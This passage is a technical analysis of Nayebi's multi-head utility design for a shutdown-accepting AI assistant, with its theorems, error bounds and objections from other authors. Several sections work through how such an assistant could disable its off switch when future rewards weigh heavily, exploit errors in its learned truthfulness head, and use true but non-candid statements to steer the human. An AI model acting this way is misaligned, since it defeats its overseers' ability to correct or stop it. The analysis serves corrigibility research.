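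The assistant maximises the weighted sum α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights must be positive and descending, and must satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

The proof requires c to be the size of the smallest non-zero penalty that head 4 can give. With B at 10 and c at 0.1, the conditions require α₁ above 2,510, α₃ above 510 and α₄ above 200, and the weights in the table satisfy them.

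This combination, which Nayebi calls lexicographic, is an ordinary real-valued utility function with finite weights, and it satisfies continuity. As with any ranking enforced by a gap between weights, its priorities hold only because the task reward is bounded and the other heads' penalties can't be arbitrarily small.

This also affects how to read Nayebi's argument for five heads. He proves that no single numerical reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain class. In these environments the agent can, among other things, rewrite its own reward. But the weighted sum is itself a single numerical reward. The assistant does better because the sum rewards waiting and honesty directly, and because the game contains no action for rewriting rewards. The revised version hard-codes the values and adds a side measure to head 4 that penalises changing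 them.

### The single-round theorem

Nayebi's first theorem states that an assistant that maximises this sum always waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and has no impact by head 4's measure. It does the task as well as it can within those limits.

The proof of the first part compares the worst result of waiting with the best result of not waiting. With the example weights, waiting scores at least 5,000 − 2,000 − 1,000 − 10 = 1,990, even if the assistant lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task. Acting at once or shutting itself down scores at most −5,000 + 2,000 + 10 = −2,990, which is at least 4,980 lower. The theorem shows that the assistant gives the human a chance to decide. Its obedience after that is built into the rules of the game, which make it shut down whenever it has waited and the human switches it off.

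The conditions don't enforce the ranking across all the heads. With the example weights, making the switch useless lowers utility by 3,000, but a lie lowers it by 4,000 because it changes head 3 from 1 to −1. If the two conflicted, the assistant would make the switch useless to avoid lying, although switch access is supposed to rank higher. They never conflict in this game because Nayebi assumes that waiting always leaves the switch intact.

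The proof for truthfulness has a gap. It replaces every false sentence with a true one, but the assistant can do this only if it knows which of its sentences are false, and in this game it can't see the full situation. Suppose a useful sentence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false. The expected penalty is 4,000/10,000 = 0.4, so the assistant sends the sentence if it adds 1 to the expected task reward. The assistant will therefore sometimes say something false. A strict ranking would prevent this, but the assistant could then say only what it was completely certain of.

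### Errors in learning and planning

A real assistant would have to learn the heads from data and would not always find the best plan. Nayebi's second theorem bounds the probability of failure in one round, where failure means acting without approval, shutting itself down, lying or having an impact. The planning error is the amount by which the assistant's expected score falls short of the best possible one. The model error is the largest difference between the learned score and the true score in any history. Then

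probability of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where the margins are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅.

With the example weights, the margins are 4,980, 2,980 and 80. If planning is perfect, the bound on failure stays within 1% only if the model error is at most about 0.19, on a total score that ranges over 18,020. If every head is off by the same amount, that amount can be at most about 0.000017. Multiplying all the weights by a thousand wouldn't help, because it would multiply the errors too.

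Nayebi's summary of the result refers to heads learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every history. A truthfulness head could be right in nearly all conversations and badly wrong in a few strange ones. If those errors raise the learned score, an assistant that maximises the score has a reason to seek out those conversations.

Accepting correction doesn't guarantee good results either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the human always approves. The assistant meets the single-round requirements and still does harm. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi assumes that shutting down at once does no harm on average and that the human switches the assistant off whenever the action is expected to be worse than shutdown. In a single round, the expected task value is then no lower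 than −B times the bound on failure.

### Many rounds

The third theorem covers a game with many rounds, in which the assistant can create new agents that inherit its five heads. It maximises the discounted sum of its weighted scores. If it corrects a mistake in one round, every later round might turn out worse, so the proof requires each margin to exceed the most that the assistant could lose later:

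ε₀ = 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅.

Nayebi states that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 at best, and that designers can otherwise clip the rewards. But this treats the three conditions separately, and raising one weight to widen its margin also raises S, which raises ε₀, the amount that all three margins must exceed. Δ₃ can't be larger than α₄, so α₄ must be above ε₀. α₂ and α₃ must also be above ε₀, and the condition on Δ₁ then puts α₁ above 2ε₀. S must therefore be more than 5ε₀, which requires 10γ/(1 − γ) to be below 1, or γ to be below 1/11. With γ that low, a reward one round away counts for less than a tenth of a reward now. Clipping the task reward doesn't raise this limit, because the calculation holds even when B is 0.

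A large γ can also cause misbehaviour. Suppose the human is about to switch the assistant off, and the assistant could instead take an unapproved action that permanently disables the switch. With the example weights, this action lowers the assistant's score by 10,000 on head 1, 3,000 on head 2 and at most 1,000 on head 4. But head 1 gives 5,000 for every later round in which the assistant waits for approval and, by its definition, nothing after shutdown. With γ at 0.9, a long series of later rounds is worth up to 45,000, so the assistant disables the switch and then goes back to asking for permission. This happens whenever γ is above about 0.74, and it illustrates the conflict between patience and shutdown in Thornley's third theorem. Designers could remove this particular incentive by making head 1 give the same score after a requested shutdown as it does for waiting.

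If the margins are large enough, the probability of any failure over T rounds is at most

(1/(Δ₁ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₂ − ε₀) + 1/(Δ₃ − ε₀)) × (planning error + 4 × model error/(1 − γ)) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

The bound is proportional to the errors but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ at 1/11, the last factor is about 2.6 billion after ten rounds. A late failure reduces discounted reward only slightly, so a planner can be nearly optimal and still fail late in the game.

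Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that starts at 0 and reaches 1 when control is gone. If none of the other failures happens, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 1 and T = 10 rounds, this bound is 95%, which is too high to offer much reassurance. The guarantee that the human benefits is even weaker, because it requires the assistant's worst expected task value to be at least B, the highest value possible, and even then allows no error.

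### Objections and replies

An agent can satisfy its top objective as written and still defeat the objective's purpose. Soares and colleagues mention an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator. One of its solutions instead used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Similarly, a courier robot told to shut down might stop its motors while a copy of its software keeps running elsewhere.

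Benavoli and colleagues reply that "shut down when told" is much clearer than most commands. "Do not kill", for example, would forbid even driving if a robot followed it strictly. People can also prepare for a shutdown, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. This reply is good for a single machine with a power switch, but weaker for software that can start other programs. Soares and colleagues consider defining safe shutdown a difficult problem in its own right.

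Nayebi addresses copying by having new agents inherit the five heads. However, no general procedure can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this from the fact that no program can always determine whether another will halt, and suggests checking behaviour over a limited number of steps instead.

Nayebi's assistant could also gain by telling the truth without being candid. Suppose delivering a parcel has an impact of 0.1, which lowers the head 4 score by 100, and a refusal has no impact. The task can add at most 20, so the assistant scores higher if the human refuses. Under head 3, it can choose any true sentence that makes a refusal more likely. The revised version adds a side measure of whether anyone could switch the assistant off, calculated on the assumption that everyone else behaves in the most favourable way. This measure detects a blocked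 switch, but not whether the assistant has talked a human into using the switch.

Another objection is that none of the heads mentions human life. One critic proposed adding human survival to head 1 or 2, since an off switch is useless if nobody is left to press it. Nayebi replied that survival fits naturally into head 4 as a side measure, and that killing everyone would already score badly there because it would destroy so many future options.

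Under that arrangement, human survival outranks the task but not honesty or deference. If survival is one of ten side measures, the penalty on that measure for the loss of all human life is 100, compared with 4,000 for a lie and 10,000 for acting without approval. The revised head 4 also compares each action with doing nothing, so it doesn't penalise the assistant for failing to prevent deaths. Some designers may want this, because an agent allowed to override its operators to save lives can also override them when it is wrong about what would save lives.

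Both sets of proofs also assume that the designers have specified the top objectives correctly. Nayebi accepts this and regards it as progress, because it leaves only the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating five quantities accurately. That describes the theorems fairly, but the estimation is harder than usual because the assistant's own choices determine which histories occur. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies, because an assistant that gains from errors in its truthfulness head has a reason to look for them.

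### Testing the designs

Neither paper reports a test of its design on a trained model. Benavoli and colleagues demonstrate preference learning on small invented examples that don't involve a shutdown button, and leave implementing their ranked utility to future work.

Nayebi proposes a way to measure each head in a language model. The deference head could use the probability that the model assigns to stopping, the truthfulness head could use checks against retrieved facts, the impact head could use changes in the model's internal representations, and the task head could use the usual score learned from human ratings. Nayebi expects the truthfulness and impact measures to work in conversations of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but says that agents that use tools for hours will need richer training data. Robots and programs that write code are harder still, because head 4 would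 have to cover a continuous or enormous range of actions.
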